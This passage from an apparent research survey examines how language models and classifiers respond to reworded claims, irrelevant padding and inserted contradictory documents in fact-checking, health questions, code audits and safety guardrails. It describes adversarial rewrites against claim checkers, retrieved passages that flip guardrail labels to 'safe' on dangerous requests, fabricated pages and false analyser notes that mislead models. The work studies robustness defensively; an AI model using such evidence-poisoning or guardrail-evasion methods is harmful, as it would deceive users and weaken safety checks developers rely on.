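One example is the false claim that the film *Reign Over Me* was made in 2010. The evidence gives 2007. A language model that was supposed to disguise the claim wrote that the film came out in 2007, with some insiders claiming 2005. The new wording changed the verdict, but it no longer included the false 2010 date, so the classifier had not been fooled into accepting that date.

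Cen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Mistral 7B rewrite 400 false FEVER claims in five ways and kept the evidence fixed. A program then split each original claim into its basic assertions, including details such as dates and quantities, and checked whether the rewrite still implied all of them. The table gives three of the results, converted from percentages to numbers of claims. Each row counts only claims that the classifier had refuted correctly before the rewrite.

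| Rewrites and classifier | Claims tested | Verdict changed | Verdict changed and claim preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, details left out or weakened; Gemma 7B | 375 | 294 | 1 |
| Mistral, more complex claims; BERT | 331 | 298 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1, more complex claims; BERT | 331 | 189 | 171 |

In the first row, 293 of the 294 changed verdicts drop out of the count. The problem can also reverse a comparison, as in the other two rows. Mistral changed more verdicts than GPT-4.1, but GPT-4.1 changed 171 while preserving the claim, over three times as many as Mistral, so the objection doesn't account for every changed verdict.

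The usual automatic filters can miss rewrites that change the claim. When GPT-4.1's rewrites left out or weakened details, 41.1% of Gemma's verdicts changed. Keeping only rewrites whose sentence embeddings were similar to the original's barely lowered this, to 40.3%, while keeping only those that preserved the claim lowered it to 2.1%. Embeddings can be close even when a crucial detail differs, as with the contradictions that Xu and colleagues studied.

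The program's verdicts matched human judgements on 87.5% of 400 rewrites, but human annotators judged that about one in five of the rewrites it accepted had changed the claim. The true number of valid attacks could therefore be even lower.

Leite and colleagues checked a sample of their persuasive rewrites by hand, covering the 15 styles they kept. They found that 90% had the same label as the original claim, 8% could no longer be verified and under 2% had the opposite label. Even if RoBERTa were marked wrong on all of the remaining 10%, that would explain at most about 10 of the 18 points it lost on FEVER, so a substantial part of the loss probably comes from real mistakes by RoBERTa.

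Their worst-case results, which come from a simulated attacker who tries all 15 versions of a claim and keeps the most damaging one, are more doubtful. This attacker lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on FEVER to 16.4% even with the correct evidence. If each version independently has a 10% chance of changing the claim's correct label, then 79% of claims have at least one version that does (1 − 0.9¹⁵). The attacker would tend to pick those versions, because they are the most likely to change the model's verdict. The chances are probably not independent, so the true share may be lower, but checking randomly sampled rewrites can't validate the ones an attacker selects.

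The same concern applies to Gupta and colleagues' shortened product descriptions. The first four to eight tokens of a description may contain the brand and colour but not the word that determines the category. Some of the 18 points their system lost may therefore be impossible for any classifier to recover.

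## Experiments that add text with no bearing on the label

Rewording a query can change its correct label, so experimenters have to check each reworded query. Adding an irrelevant document avoids this check, because the query stays the same and the document contains no evidence about its label. A classifier that ignored the added documents would predict the same labels as before.

These experiments are also the control condition for tests with contradictory documents. A contradictory page makes the input longer, fills another slot in the template and adds words on the topic, besides contradicting the correct label. If the label then flips, any of these changes could be responsible. To measure the effect of the contradiction, researchers also need to add an irrelevant page of the same length in the same place, and to run the unchanged input twice. Suppose they get these results (the numbers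 are invented):

| Difference between the two runs | Labels that flip |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| An irrelevant page | 9% |
| A contradictory page | 21% |

The contradiction accounts for roughly 12 of the 21 points. Without the other two rows, a reader would attribute all 21 to it. The top row also matters because Pavlíček and colleagues found that their claim checker sometimes gave different verdicts on identical inputs.

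*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) added unrelated positive, neutral or negative text to descriptions of behaviour that a model had to judge. On average, negative text moved GPT-4.1's probability for the verdict "wrong" by 35.4 points, and neutral text moved it by 22.7 points. For the verdict "good", negative and neutral text had almost the same effect (10.9 and 10.7 points). Without neutral text as a control, the shifts from negative text could be mistaken for an effect of emotion alone.

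In *Internal Verdicts Track Evidence* (2026), a model's internal signal for "false" rose sharply when it read two sources that disagreed. A control kept the wording but made the second source agree with the first. The signal still rose roughly 250- to 3,000-fold compared with plain facts, and real disagreement added only about another factor of ten. Most of the apparent response to conflict therefore came from the sentence template. The control had only 20 items and measured internal signals rather than labels, but it is also easy to mistake a template effect for a response to conflict when counting label flips.

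### Nonsense words before exam questions

Meaningless text is the cleanest kind of irrelevant text. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) made 10,000 pseudo-words such as "cfkywa" out of random letters and placed about 10,000 tokens of them before benchmark questions. They tested eight models on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, and two with open answers, Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA. They turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning or set it as low as possible.

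Each model answered each question 20 times on its own and 20 times with nonsense in front, twice for each of ten different passages. For question i, let Δᵢ be the share of correct answers with the nonsense minus the share without it. The study reports three averages:

- **Change in accuracy:** the mean of Δᵢ over all questions.
- **Instability:** the mean of |Δᵢ|, which ignores whether a change helped or hurt.
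- **Worst-tenth loss:** the mean drop over the 10% of questions with the lowest Δᵢ.

Suppose there are ten questions. The model's success rate rises from 20% to 80% on one, falls from 90% to 30% on another and stays the same on the rest. Accuracy doesn't change because the gain and the loss cancel out, as repaired and broken labels can. The worst-tenth loss is 60%, and instability is 12% because it adds the gain and the loss before averaging over the ten questions.

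Instability and worst-tenth loss would both be above zero even if the nonsense had no effect. If a model is right half the time on a question, two sets of 20 answers will differ by about 13 points on average by chance. These differences don't cancel out, because instability uses absolute values and worst-tenth loss selects the worst questions. To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues simulated 1,000 experiments by randomly sampling answers given without nonsense and treating some of them as if they came from the nonsense condition. They then subtracted the simulated average of each measure from the real result. For GPT-5.5 on GPQA, the correction lowered instability from 9.5% to 4.9% and worst-tenth loss from 28.9% to 12.2%.

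The table shows corrected results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Accuracy alone | Change in accuracy | Instability | Worst-tenth loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.8% | +0.6 | 4.9% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.3% | −0.9 | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 50.7% | −3.0 | 11.3% | 53.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.2% | +8.5 | 13.6% | 21.5% |

GPT-5.5's and GPT-4.1's accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any of the four sets, but on its worst tenth of GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 lost almost twice as much as GPT-5.5. Mistral had the highest worst-tenth loss in the study, 53.2%. Gemini had the highest instability, 13.6%, but mostly gained from the nonsense text, so high instability doesn't show whether the text helps or harms.

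Zhang and colleagues checked the results for the worst tenth of questions by using half of the answers to pick the worst questions and the other half to measure the loss. The loss was 61.7% for Mistral and 15.6% for GPT-5.5, so it isn't a by-product of selecting questions that did badly by chance.

One question was which team finished second in Group C of the 2018–19 Champions League. GPT-5.4 correctly answered Liverpool when given the question alone, but answered Napoli when a passage of nonsense was added. A claim checker that relied partly on its memory could presumably make the same kind of error.

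Even 10 tokens of nonsense changed some answers. Longer passages generally changed more, though GPT-5.5's worst-tenth loss stopped growing at 100 tokens. Length also affected which answers changed. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens were almost uncorrelated (0.08) with those caused by 10,000.

Random web pages and unrelated earlier questions with their answers also made the models unstable. The earlier questions caused the most instability, perhaps because they look like the task itself. Changes from different kinds of text were only moderately correlated, at 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA. A good control for a contradictory web page is therefore an irrelevant web page of similar length rather than a string of nonsense.

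Letting a model reason before answering reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to think step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3% to 1.3% and its worst-tenth loss from 19.7% to 6.4%. Raising the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 from medium to high did not reduce the worst-tenth loss further. Training a model to follow instructions can make it less stable. On an older exam benchmark, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 4 12B had a worst-tenth loss of 40.7%, against 24.5% for the base version.

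All of these tasks are question answering, and none of the models received retrieved evidence. The multiple-choice sets resemble classification, but a classifier with two or three fixed labels could be more or less stable than the models tested here.

### Which answers change, and in which direction

Zhang and colleagues found no sign that the same questions are fragile for every model. The changes on individual MMLU-Pro questions had an average correlation of 0.00 between models. They were not random, however, because the changes measured from two halves of the same model's answers had an average correlation of 0.73. Since the fragile questions differ from model to model, a developer who switches models has to look for them again.

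A model's uncertainty partly predicts how much irrelevant text will affect its answers. Zhang and colleagues measured uncertainty by how often GPT-5.4 answered a question correctly on its own, with 50% counted as most uncertain. Uncertainty had a correlation of 0.21 with the size of the change and almost none with its direction. The correlation with size was 0.66 before correction, but that figure was inflated because the same answers went into both measures. Noise in the data would have limited even a perfect relationship to a correlation of about 0.43, so 0.21 is more substantial than it looks.

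They also had three language models flag questions that were ambiguous or lacked necessary information. The number of flags predicted neither the size nor the direction of the change. Kawada and Kellis's rule can still hold, because it is about a model's margin rather than the wording of the query, and a model can have a large margin on an ambiguous question and a small one on a clear but difficult question. Exam questions are also a weak test of whether under-specified queries are the most sensitive, since 58% of them received no flags and only 5% received all three. Two-word search queries might give a different result.

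In *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave four small image-and-text models yes-or-no questions about pictures, with and without a random Wikipedia passage, and directly measured the margin between "yes" and "no". Adding the passage flipped between 2.3% and 20.5% of the answers, depending on the model and the benchmark. Most of the flips occurred where the margin was small without the passage.

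The new margin of "yes" over "no" roughly followed a straight line:

margin with text = a × margin without text + b

This has the same form as Kawada and Kellis's rule, with a as the weight on the model's initial prediction and b as the tilt. Irrelevant text should leave a at 1 and b at 0. For LLaVA-1.5 7B on one benchmark, a was 0.55 and b was −1.05. With these values, the new margin is negative if the old margin was below 1.05 / 0.55 = 1.9, so the model would tend to switch from "yes" to "no" if its initial probability for "yes" was under about 87%.

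Wang and colleagues suggest that the weight falls because a model divides a fixed amount of attention among all the tokens in its input, so extra text leaves less for the picture and the question. This would explain a weight below 1 even when the text has no bearing on the label, but it doesn't explain why the tilt was towards "no".

That tilt can be consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that the direction of a change is unpredictable, because they measured a different kind of direction. A drift towards "no" corrects answers that should have been "no" and makes wrong those that should have been "yes". If both kinds of change are common, there will seem to be no overall direction when we count only right and wrong answers.

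The sentence introducing the text also affected the results. When Wang and colleagues described the passage as possibly related to the image, the flip rate of Qwen2-VL 7B on one benchmark rose from 4.3% to 42.0%. Most retrieval templates similarly present their documents as relevant, so part of a classifier's sensitivity may come from the template. However, the four models tested were small ones from 2023 to 2025 judging images, and two of them hardly reacted to the sentence on that benchmark.

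### Wikipedia passages and safety classifiers

She and colleagues tested safety classifiers (often called guardrails), which output "safe" or "unsafe", with retrieved text. A Wikipedia passage retrieved for a request may be on the same topic, but it doesn't affect whether the request is dangerous.

She and colleagues collected 6,795 dangerous requests from seven benchmarks and used BM25 to retrieve five Wikipedia passages for each. Five classifiers labelled every request with and without the passages. Three were versions of Llama Guard, which Meta trained for this job, and two were OpenAI's open GPT-oss models with a suitable prompt. The classifiers also labelled about 54,000 replies from eight chatbots. For each reply, only the passages shown with the request changed.

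| | Requests | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Average flip rate | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Range across classifiers | 3–24% | 5–15% |
| Harmful flips as a share of all flips | 72% | 64% |

The 64% comes from 150 flips that the researchers labelled by hand, 30 for each classifier. The share ranged from 33% for Llama Guard 3 to 80% for Llama Guard 4. A classifier that was stable on requests wasn't always stable on replies. For example, GPT-oss-20B had the second-lowest flip rate on requests and the highest on replies.

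The 72% needs careful interpretation because every request in the main test was dangerous. A harmful flip could only go from "unsafe" to "safe", so any general drift towards "safe" would make most flips harmful. To check this, She and colleagues repeated the test on 1,569 safe requests that look dangerous. About 14% of the labels flipped, but only 33% of those flips were harmful. The passages seem to push the classifiers towards "safe", which is the wrong label only for dangerous requests.

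If we apply these averages to 1,000 dangerous and 1,000 safe requests, about 249 labels flip and 124 of the flips are harmful, so accuracy on the mixture would hardly change. Most developers would still be worse off, because more dangerous requests would get through. Ordinary safe requests would probably benefit less than the safe requests behind these averages, because classifiers rarely label ordinary ones "unsafe".

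The drift was much weaker on replies. The researchers labelled 200 flips by hand, including 50 on replies to safe requests, and 46.5% went from "safe" to "unsafe". Of the 200, 63.5% changed a correct label to a wrong one. This doesn't prove that the passages pushed the classifiers towards wrong answers. If a classifier is right most of the time, most random flips would also make a correct label wrong.

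She and colleagues then varied the number of passages. Most of the flips already occurred with one passage. On replies, GPT-oss-20B's flip rate rose from 12.4% with one passage to 15.5% with eight, while the other classifiers' rates rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points. The number of passages affected the kind of flip more than the flip rate. For Llama Guard 4, the harmful share of flips on requests rose from 55% with one passage to 95% with ten.

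The relevance of the retrieved passages had a modest effect on how often predictions flipped. Replacing them with random passages lowered the flip rate on replies by 1.4 to 2.6 points for four of the five classifiers. On requests, it lowered the rate for three classifiers and raised it for two. Much of the instability remained even when the passage was unrelated to the topic. Using the embedding retriever Contriever instead of BM25 lowered most flip rates, but many predictions still flipped.

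They also tried two general remedies:

- **More reasoning.** Setting GPT-oss-120B to high reasoning effort lowered its flip rate by about 0.5 points on requests and 1.5 on replies. GPT-oss-20B ran out of tokens before giving a label in about 20% of cases.
- **A warning in the prompt.** Telling the classifiers to ignore retrieved passages lowered the flip rate for all five on replies but for only three on requests. On requests, it also raised the harmful share of the remaining flips for four of the five.

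The study didn't measure how many labels flip when a classifier reads the same input twice. That number is probably small, because the researchers used settings that always pick the most probable output, but even a little noise would matter when flip rates are only 3% to 5%.

### Claim checkers with irrelevant evidence

In claim checking, a system that has only irrelevant evidence should normally answer "not enough information". Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* by removing the real evidence for 300 claims and leaving only passages written for other claims. Their systems still gave a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims. Some of these verdicts may be correct, because the claims came from published fact-checks that the models could have remembered. Without a test of the same claims with no passages, we can't tell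 whether the irrelevant passages prompted any of the verdicts.

Other experiments keep the real evidence and add text to it. Yu, Heyman and colleagues (2026), in *A Reality Check of Inference-Time Context Augmentation Methods*, inserted text after one sentence of the context at a time. The inserted text was either blank spaces, a copy or paraphrase of that sentence, or an explanation written by the model making the prediction or by a stronger one. They used seven open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. One of their three datasets, DRUID, has 2,669 real claims, each labelled as supported or refuted, with evidence from the web.

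Adding only blank spaces changed between 0.7% and 7.4% of the DRUID verdicts, depending on the model. For most models, the number of verdicts corrected was nearly the same as the number made wrong.

Sometimes such text raises accuracy, and then it is unclear whether it helped the model or merely disturbed it. Repeating the experiment doesn't settle this, since the models always choose the most probable label and would produce the same gain again. Yu and colleagues therefore designed a *sign-randomisation test*, which works as follows:

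1. For each inserted text, calculate the margin of the correct label over its strongest rival, before and after. The difference is the change in margin.
2. Toss a coin for each change. On heads, keep its sign, and on tails, reverse it.
3. Count how many labels these randomised changes would repair and break. Repeat 1,000 times to get the range expected from changes of the same size with no consistent direction.
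4. A method passes if it repairs more labels than the upper end of the 95% range and does not break more than the upper end of its own range.

Suppose adding blank spaces raises a margin from −0.3 to +0.2, which corrects the label. If the change had the opposite sign, the margin would fall to −0.8 and the label would stay wrong. If every change in an experiment raised the margin, the experiment would correct about twice as many labels as it would with the sign of each change set by a coin toss. If the changes were as likely to lower the margin as to raise it, the two counts would be about equal.

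These are some of the DRUID results with blank spaces:

| Model | Repaired | Repaired by random changes | Broken | Broken by random changes | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.4% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.3% | Yes |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1.1% | Yes |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.1% | 2.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% | No |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.3% | No |

Blank spaces passed for two of the seven models, copies for three, paraphrases for one, and each of the two kinds of explanation for three. The total of 12 passes in 35 tests was higher than on either of the other datasets. Adding information did not always improve accuracy. For example, explanations by the stronger model lowered OLMo 3 7B's accuracy on DRUID from 85.0% to 77.0%.

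On a set of medical exam questions, adding blank spaces raised the accuracy of the smallest model, OLMo 2 1B, from 21.2% to 24.7%. The spaces changed 18.8% of the answers from wrong to right and 15.3% from right to wrong, both about twice what random changes would produce. They pushed the model away from the answers it gave without them, and accuracy rose because most of those answers were wrong.

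A failed test doesn't prove that a gain was luck. Explanations by the stronger model raised Gemma 3 4B's accuracy on the medical questions by 9.3 points, correcting 14.1% of the answers and making 4.7% wrong. The explanations failed the test because random changes would have made only 3.5% wrong, yet a developer might accept three corrections for every new error. A pass can also be misleading, because the test randomizes each position in a text separately, although the effects at different positions in the same text are probably related. This makes the range of results expected by chance too narrow and the test too easy to pass, which may be why even blank spaces sometimes passed.

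The flips again came mostly from cases near the decision boundary, where the margin is close to zero. Flips that corrected a prediction and flips that made it wrong moved the margin by similar amounts in opposite directions. Among DRUID verdicts that inserted text could change, it did so at a little under half of the positions. Yu and colleagues tried to predict which positions would change the verdict from ten features of the sentences, such as length and words shared with the claim, but did no better than chance.

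### Correct examples that lower accuracy

Some classifiers retrieve labelled examples instead of evidence, as REIC does for customer messages. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* that a set of these examples can lower accuracy even when every label is correct.

The main test was sentiment classification with 32 labelled examples in the prompt. The researchers edited some examples to reverse their sentiment and updated the labels so that they stayed correct. For instance, "I can say … that this film is wonderful" with the label "positive" became "I can't say … that this film is wonderful" with the label "negative". As a control, they replaced examples with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east".

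| Model | Original examples | All 32 edited | All 32 replaced with neutral facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% | 56.9% | 85.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.9% | 66.0% | 95.1% |
| Gemma 4 2B | 99.8% | 83.2% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100.0% | 92.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

Llama 2 lost 43 points with the edited examples and 14 with the neutral facts, so about a third of the 43-point loss came from losing the useful examples and the rest from the edited ones. For Llama 3.1, losing the useful examples accounts for only about 4 of the 33 points lost with the edited examples.

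The likely explanation is that the model picks up a rule from the examples as a group. If every example containing "wonderful" is labeled "negative", a small model may start to reverse the sentiment of ordinary sentences too. In line with this, when the test sentences contained the same kind of negation, Llama 2's accuracy rose from 48.0% with the original examples to 88.7% with the edited ones.

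Scores fell only slightly when some, but not all, of the examples were edited. With half of them edited, Llama 2 scored 95.0% and Llama 3.1 scored 96.6%. Scores for the largest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models barely changed even when all 32 examples were edited.

A retriever would do little to keep such examples out. The edited sentences shared most of their words with the originals. When Qiu and colleagues ranked both versions with BM25, the top eight examples overlapped by 93% on average. A retriever that matches a customer's message to similar earlier ones could therefore return correctly labelled examples that nearly all contain a negation the new message lacks.

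## Experiments that insert one contradictory document

Unlike an irrelevant page, which should not affect the label, a contradictory page is evidence that a classifier has to weigh against the rest of its input. To measure how often classifiers get this wrong, researchers take cases that a classifier labels correctly, add to each one document that asserts the opposite, and count how many labels become wrong. They keep everything else the same. In the Harbour Bridge example, they would add the page with the 1930 opening date to search results that had produced the label "supported".

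Every case starts with the right label, so every flip in this design is harmful. The flip rate depends on more than the contradiction, however, and a study has to control several other things:

- the document's position, since the first document has the most influence on some models and the last on others
- its length, since a long page fills more of the input and may count several times if the system cuts it into passages
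- its style, since a coherent article changes more answers than a sentence with one word swapped
- the number of other documents that support the correct label
- the classifier's confidence in the label beforehand, which affects how strong a document must be to overturn it

An irrelevant page of the same length shows how many labels would have flipped anyway.

### Results from question answering

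Most early experiments of this kind tested question answering. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) recorded eight models' answers to questions asked without any documents, then gave the models text that contradicted those answers. When the text was an existing one with only a name swapped, the models tended to keep their answers, perhaps because the edited text made little sense. One such text called London the capital of the USA but still mentioned the Washington Monument. When ChatGPT wrote a coherent passage for the opposite answer, the models usually adopted that answer.

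The part of the study closest to classification used StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that require combining several facts. The table shows how often two of the models kept their initial answer, excluding replies of "uncertain".

| Passages for the initial answer | Passages against it | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2.6% | 13.0% |
| 1 | 2 | 26.8% | 46.0% |
| 1 | 1 | 50.0% | 72.8% |
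| 2 | 1 | 72.6% | 88.7% |
| 2 | 0 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

Xie and colleagues describe the models' preference for evidence that agrees with them as confirmation bias, but this preference can also be consistent with Bayes' rule. If the passages on each side are equally strong, they cancel out, and the model should keep its initial answer. By that standard, GPT-4 and ChatGPT gave up their answers too often. However, the passages may not have been equally strong, and some of the initial answers were wrong.

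The order of the passages had opposite effects on ChatGPT and PaLM 2. With one passage on each side, ChatGPT kept its StrategyQA answer 59.5% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 42.2% when the contradicting one did. For PaLM 2, the figures were 43.6% and 76.9%. GPT-4's rate varied by only 3 points. A study that always puts the contradictory document last would therefore overstate ChatGPT's robustness and understate PaLM 2's.

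*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) altered the answer inside a correct document, which kept length and style nearly constant. Its 1,294 questions covered drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. Only two of the six models adopted wrong retrieved content over their own correct answer more than 60% of the time, though the paper is often cited as finding this for models in general. The first three columns of figures cover cases where the model was right and the document wrong, and the last covers the reverse.

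| Model | Kept the right answer | Adopted the document's wrong answer | Gave some other answer | Adopted the document's right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% | 90.1% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 13.7% | 84.1% |
| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 26.3% | 79.3% |

Llama 3 adopted the altered document's wrong answer less often than GPT-4o but lost more of its own right answers (79% compared with 67%), because the document often led it to a third answer. Counting only adopted answers would therefore wrongly rank Llama 3 as the more robust model. The table also shows that a model can resist wrong documents without ignoring right ones, since Claude Opus kept far more right answers than GPT-4o and accepted corrections just as often.

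The further a document's altered answer was from the truth, the less often models adopted it. Wu and colleagues might replace Miami with nearby Fort Lauderdale, for example, or with the absurd "Miameme". Models also adopted the altered answer less often when they were more confident in their own. Adoption fell by 1 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the subject, for every 10-point increase in the probability a model gave its own answer. When the researchers added four more documents on similar topics, GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 38% of the time instead of 58%. Claude Opus improved less, from 29% to 24%, and also adopted correct answers less often (78%, down from 90%).

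Park and Lee (2024), in *Toward Robust RALMs*, used a setup closer to ordinary retrieval. They gave each model the top five Wikipedia passages for a question and kept only the questions it answered correctly. Then they inserted, at a random position, one passage written by a language model to support a similar but wrong answer. On Natural Questions, the models still answered between 58% and 83% of these questions correctly. GPT-4o-mini answered 74.8% correctly, switched to the inserted passage's answer on 16.1%, and gave some other reply on the remaining 9%.

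Most of this 25-point loss seems to come from the contradiction rather than from having a sixth passage. In a related test, GPT-4o-mini kept 97.3% of its right answers when the extra passage was random, and 90.9% when it covered a similar topic without contradicting the answer. These figures are only roughly comparable because the prompt in that test also allowed the reply "unanswerable".

All of these tests except StrategyQA allow thousands of possible answers. The rates at which models adopt wrong answers probably don't carry over to a fixed set of labels, where an equally reliable document is weaker evidence. The effects of style, order, quantity and confidence are more likely to carry over, because none of them requires an open set of answers.

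### Tests with fixed answers

Contradictory documents still mislead current models when they choose from a fixed list of answers. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on multiple-choice questions about psychology, economics and health. It used only the 86 questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. This matters because a single correct answer may be a guess, which can change without any document. For each question, a language model wrote an encyclopedia-style article supporting the most plausible wrong option.

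The models chose the article's option in most cases. GPT and Claude kept the right answer most often, while Gemini behaved more like the two open models. However, the models mostly did not follow the documents in a set of questions from FaithEval, an older benchmark, where the documents contradict common sense. ClashEval similarly found that implausible documents have less influence.

Only about a third of the replies mentioned a conflict between the document and what the model knew, but those replies were much more likely to give the right answer. This doesn't prove that prompting a model to mention conflicts would help, since a model that knows a fact well could be more likely both to mention the conflict and to answer correctly. Gemini and the Qwen model sometimes pointed out the conflict and still chose the document's option, much as Kawada and Kellis's models adopted solutions they had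 rejected.

Researchers have run such tests on claim checkers for longer. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) surveys 53 methods of misleading them, 13 of which alter or add evidence. Some methods mainly hide the real evidence, so the checker returns "not enough information", while others reverse its verdict. Accuracy fell further as researchers added more fabricated documents. Checkers did worst when no competing evidence was available, and even a little refuting evidence gave some protection.

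Predictions were especially easy to change for claims whose correct label was "not enough information". This makes sense, because there is no opposing evidence to outweigh. Pavlíček and colleagues' checker made a similar mistake when it gave verdicts on claims that its passages probably didn't settle. The survey mostly covers small models such as BERT, and its studies don't share a benchmark, so their effect sizes can't be ranked.

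### Health questions with one web page

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) used real web pages and two labels. Each question asks whether a treatment works, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy. The correct label is based on medical evidence, and human assessors had already judged which pages agreed with it ("helpful") and which promoted the wrong answer ("harmful"). The model wrote a free-text reply, and a second language model judged whether the reply said the treatment works. A third model repeated this step and mostly agreed with the second.

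The researchers asked 27 questions about general health and 22 about COVID-19, pairing each question with every page, one page at a time. They also tested pages that a language model had written from scratch to argue for the wrong answer. The table gives the share of correct replies to neutrally worded questions.

| Page next to the question | GPT-4.1, general health | GPT-5, general health | GPT-4.1, COVID-19 | GPT-5, COVID-19 |
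|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 81.6% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| Helpful web page | 98.2% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 94.8% |
| Harmful web page | 37.7% | 43.4% | 70.3% | 80.2% |
| Page written from scratch | 4.4% | 2.6% | 19.2% | 31.1% |

On general health questions, a helpful page raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 9 points and a harmful one lowered it by 51. The gain was smaller partly because accuracy could rise by at most 11 points. The drop is still striking because GPT-4.1 could answer most of these questions from memory.

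Both models were much more resistant on COVID-19. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained their models harder against misinformation about the pandemic. The pages also came from different collections, one of news articles and one of general web pages, which could explain part of the difference.

GPT-4.1's accuracy varied widely with how the wrong answer was presented. On general health, it was 38% with the original harmful pages, 61% to 63% when a language model had rewritten or paraphrased them, and 35% when a language model had instead reversed the facts in helpful pages. Rewriting may have softened some of the claims, so style might not be the only cause. A test with only one kind of contradictory page could have put GPT-4.1's accuracy anywhere from 4% to 63%.

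GPT-4.1 was also less accurate when the user presupposed the wrong answer, for instance by saying that a doctor had recommended a useless treatment. Its accuracy fell from 88.9% to 66.7% without any page, and from 37.7% to 32.6% with a harmful page.

The figures are less precise than the reported margins of error imply, because those margins treat each page as independent, while the 175 harmful pages on general health belong to only 27 questions. The study also had no condition with an irrelevant page. It didn't limit the count to questions that the model had answered correctly on its own, so the drop in accuracy is a net effect and the number of harmful flips could be higher.

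### Whether one correct page is enough

Amirshahi and colleagues then gave GPT-4.1 a helpful page together with one that argued for the wrong answer. The results were clearest for general-health questions worded to favour the correct answer. Accuracy on these was 92.5% without any page and 1.7% with only a misleading page written from scratch. Adding a helpful page raised accuracy to 39.1% when it came first and 45.0% when it came second. The margins of error overlap, so the order made little difference.

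One correct page therefore recovered less than half of the loss. If the pages had been equally strong, they should have cancelled out and left accuracy near 92.5%. The page written from scratch evidently had more influence than the accurate one, perhaps because it addressed the exact question and argued for only one answer.

With eight helpful passages and two contrary ones, accuracy was often 100%. With two helpful and eight contrary passages, it fell to about 4% for the most harmful kind of document and 26% for helpful pages whose facts had been reversed, even when the question favoured the correct answer. The majority always came first, so position could explain some of the difference. Retrieving one good page among several bad ones would probably not be enough to protect a classifier.

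### Code audits and the direction of a claim

A contradictory page about zinc is hard to check without outside knowledge. In *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026), by contrast, the model could check every false statement against its own input. Its task was to label C or C++ functions as vulnerable or safe. The functions came in pairs, one version with a security flaw and one after programmers had fixed it, so the fix determined the correct labels.

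Next to the code, the model received notes from a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it. Liu and Gao compared true notes with two kinds of false ones:

- A *false assurance*, added to a vulnerable function, claims that the missing safety check exists. In one case, it cites line 12 as the check that a number is not negative, but line 12 only returns an error code.
- A *false alarm*, added to a repaired function, claims that a check is missing when it is there.

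The true notes were about the same operations in the same functions. They are a stricter control than an irrelevant page because the topic, position and format stay the same and mainly the truth changes. The table shows accuracy for the first four models.

| Model | Vulnerable: true notes | Vulnerable: false assurance | Repaired: true notes | Repaired: false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-chat | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
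| DeepSeek-flash, with reasoning | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
| Qwen-plus | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

False assurances made DeepSeek-chat miss more flaws, whereas false alarms made it more accurate. Its answers suggest that this is because it compared the alarms with the code more often. After an alarm, it typically went to the line in question, found the check and dismissed the note, but after an assurance it more often repeated the note as fact and moved on.

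Accuracy can hide how far a note moves a model. DeepSeek-flash and Qwen-plus called most functions vulnerable anyway, so an assurance didn't stop them catching flaws, and an alarm had little room to push them further. Liu and Gao therefore also measured how far each false note moved labels towards its own claim:

shift from an assurance = P("safe" with false assurance) − P("safe" with true notes)

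shift from an alarm = P("vulnerable" with false alarm) − P("vulnerable" with true notes)

For DeepSeek-chat, the two shifts are about +11 and −12 points, a difference of 23. If the notes only made a model more or less willing to report flaws, the shifts should be about equal.

Liu and Gao derived this measure from the first four models, then wrote down a prediction and tested it on seven new models. The difference averaged 16 points, with a 95% interval from 10 to 24, and was positive for six of the seven. In four of the new models, false assurances significantly lowered the share of flaws caught, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms didn't significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven models.

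The difference could arise because the models don't verify assurances, or because they can't, since establishing that a check is missing from the code is harder than finding one that exists. The evidence favours the first explanation, at least for DeepSeek-chat. While auditing code, it disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it in a separate call to verify each claim, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances.

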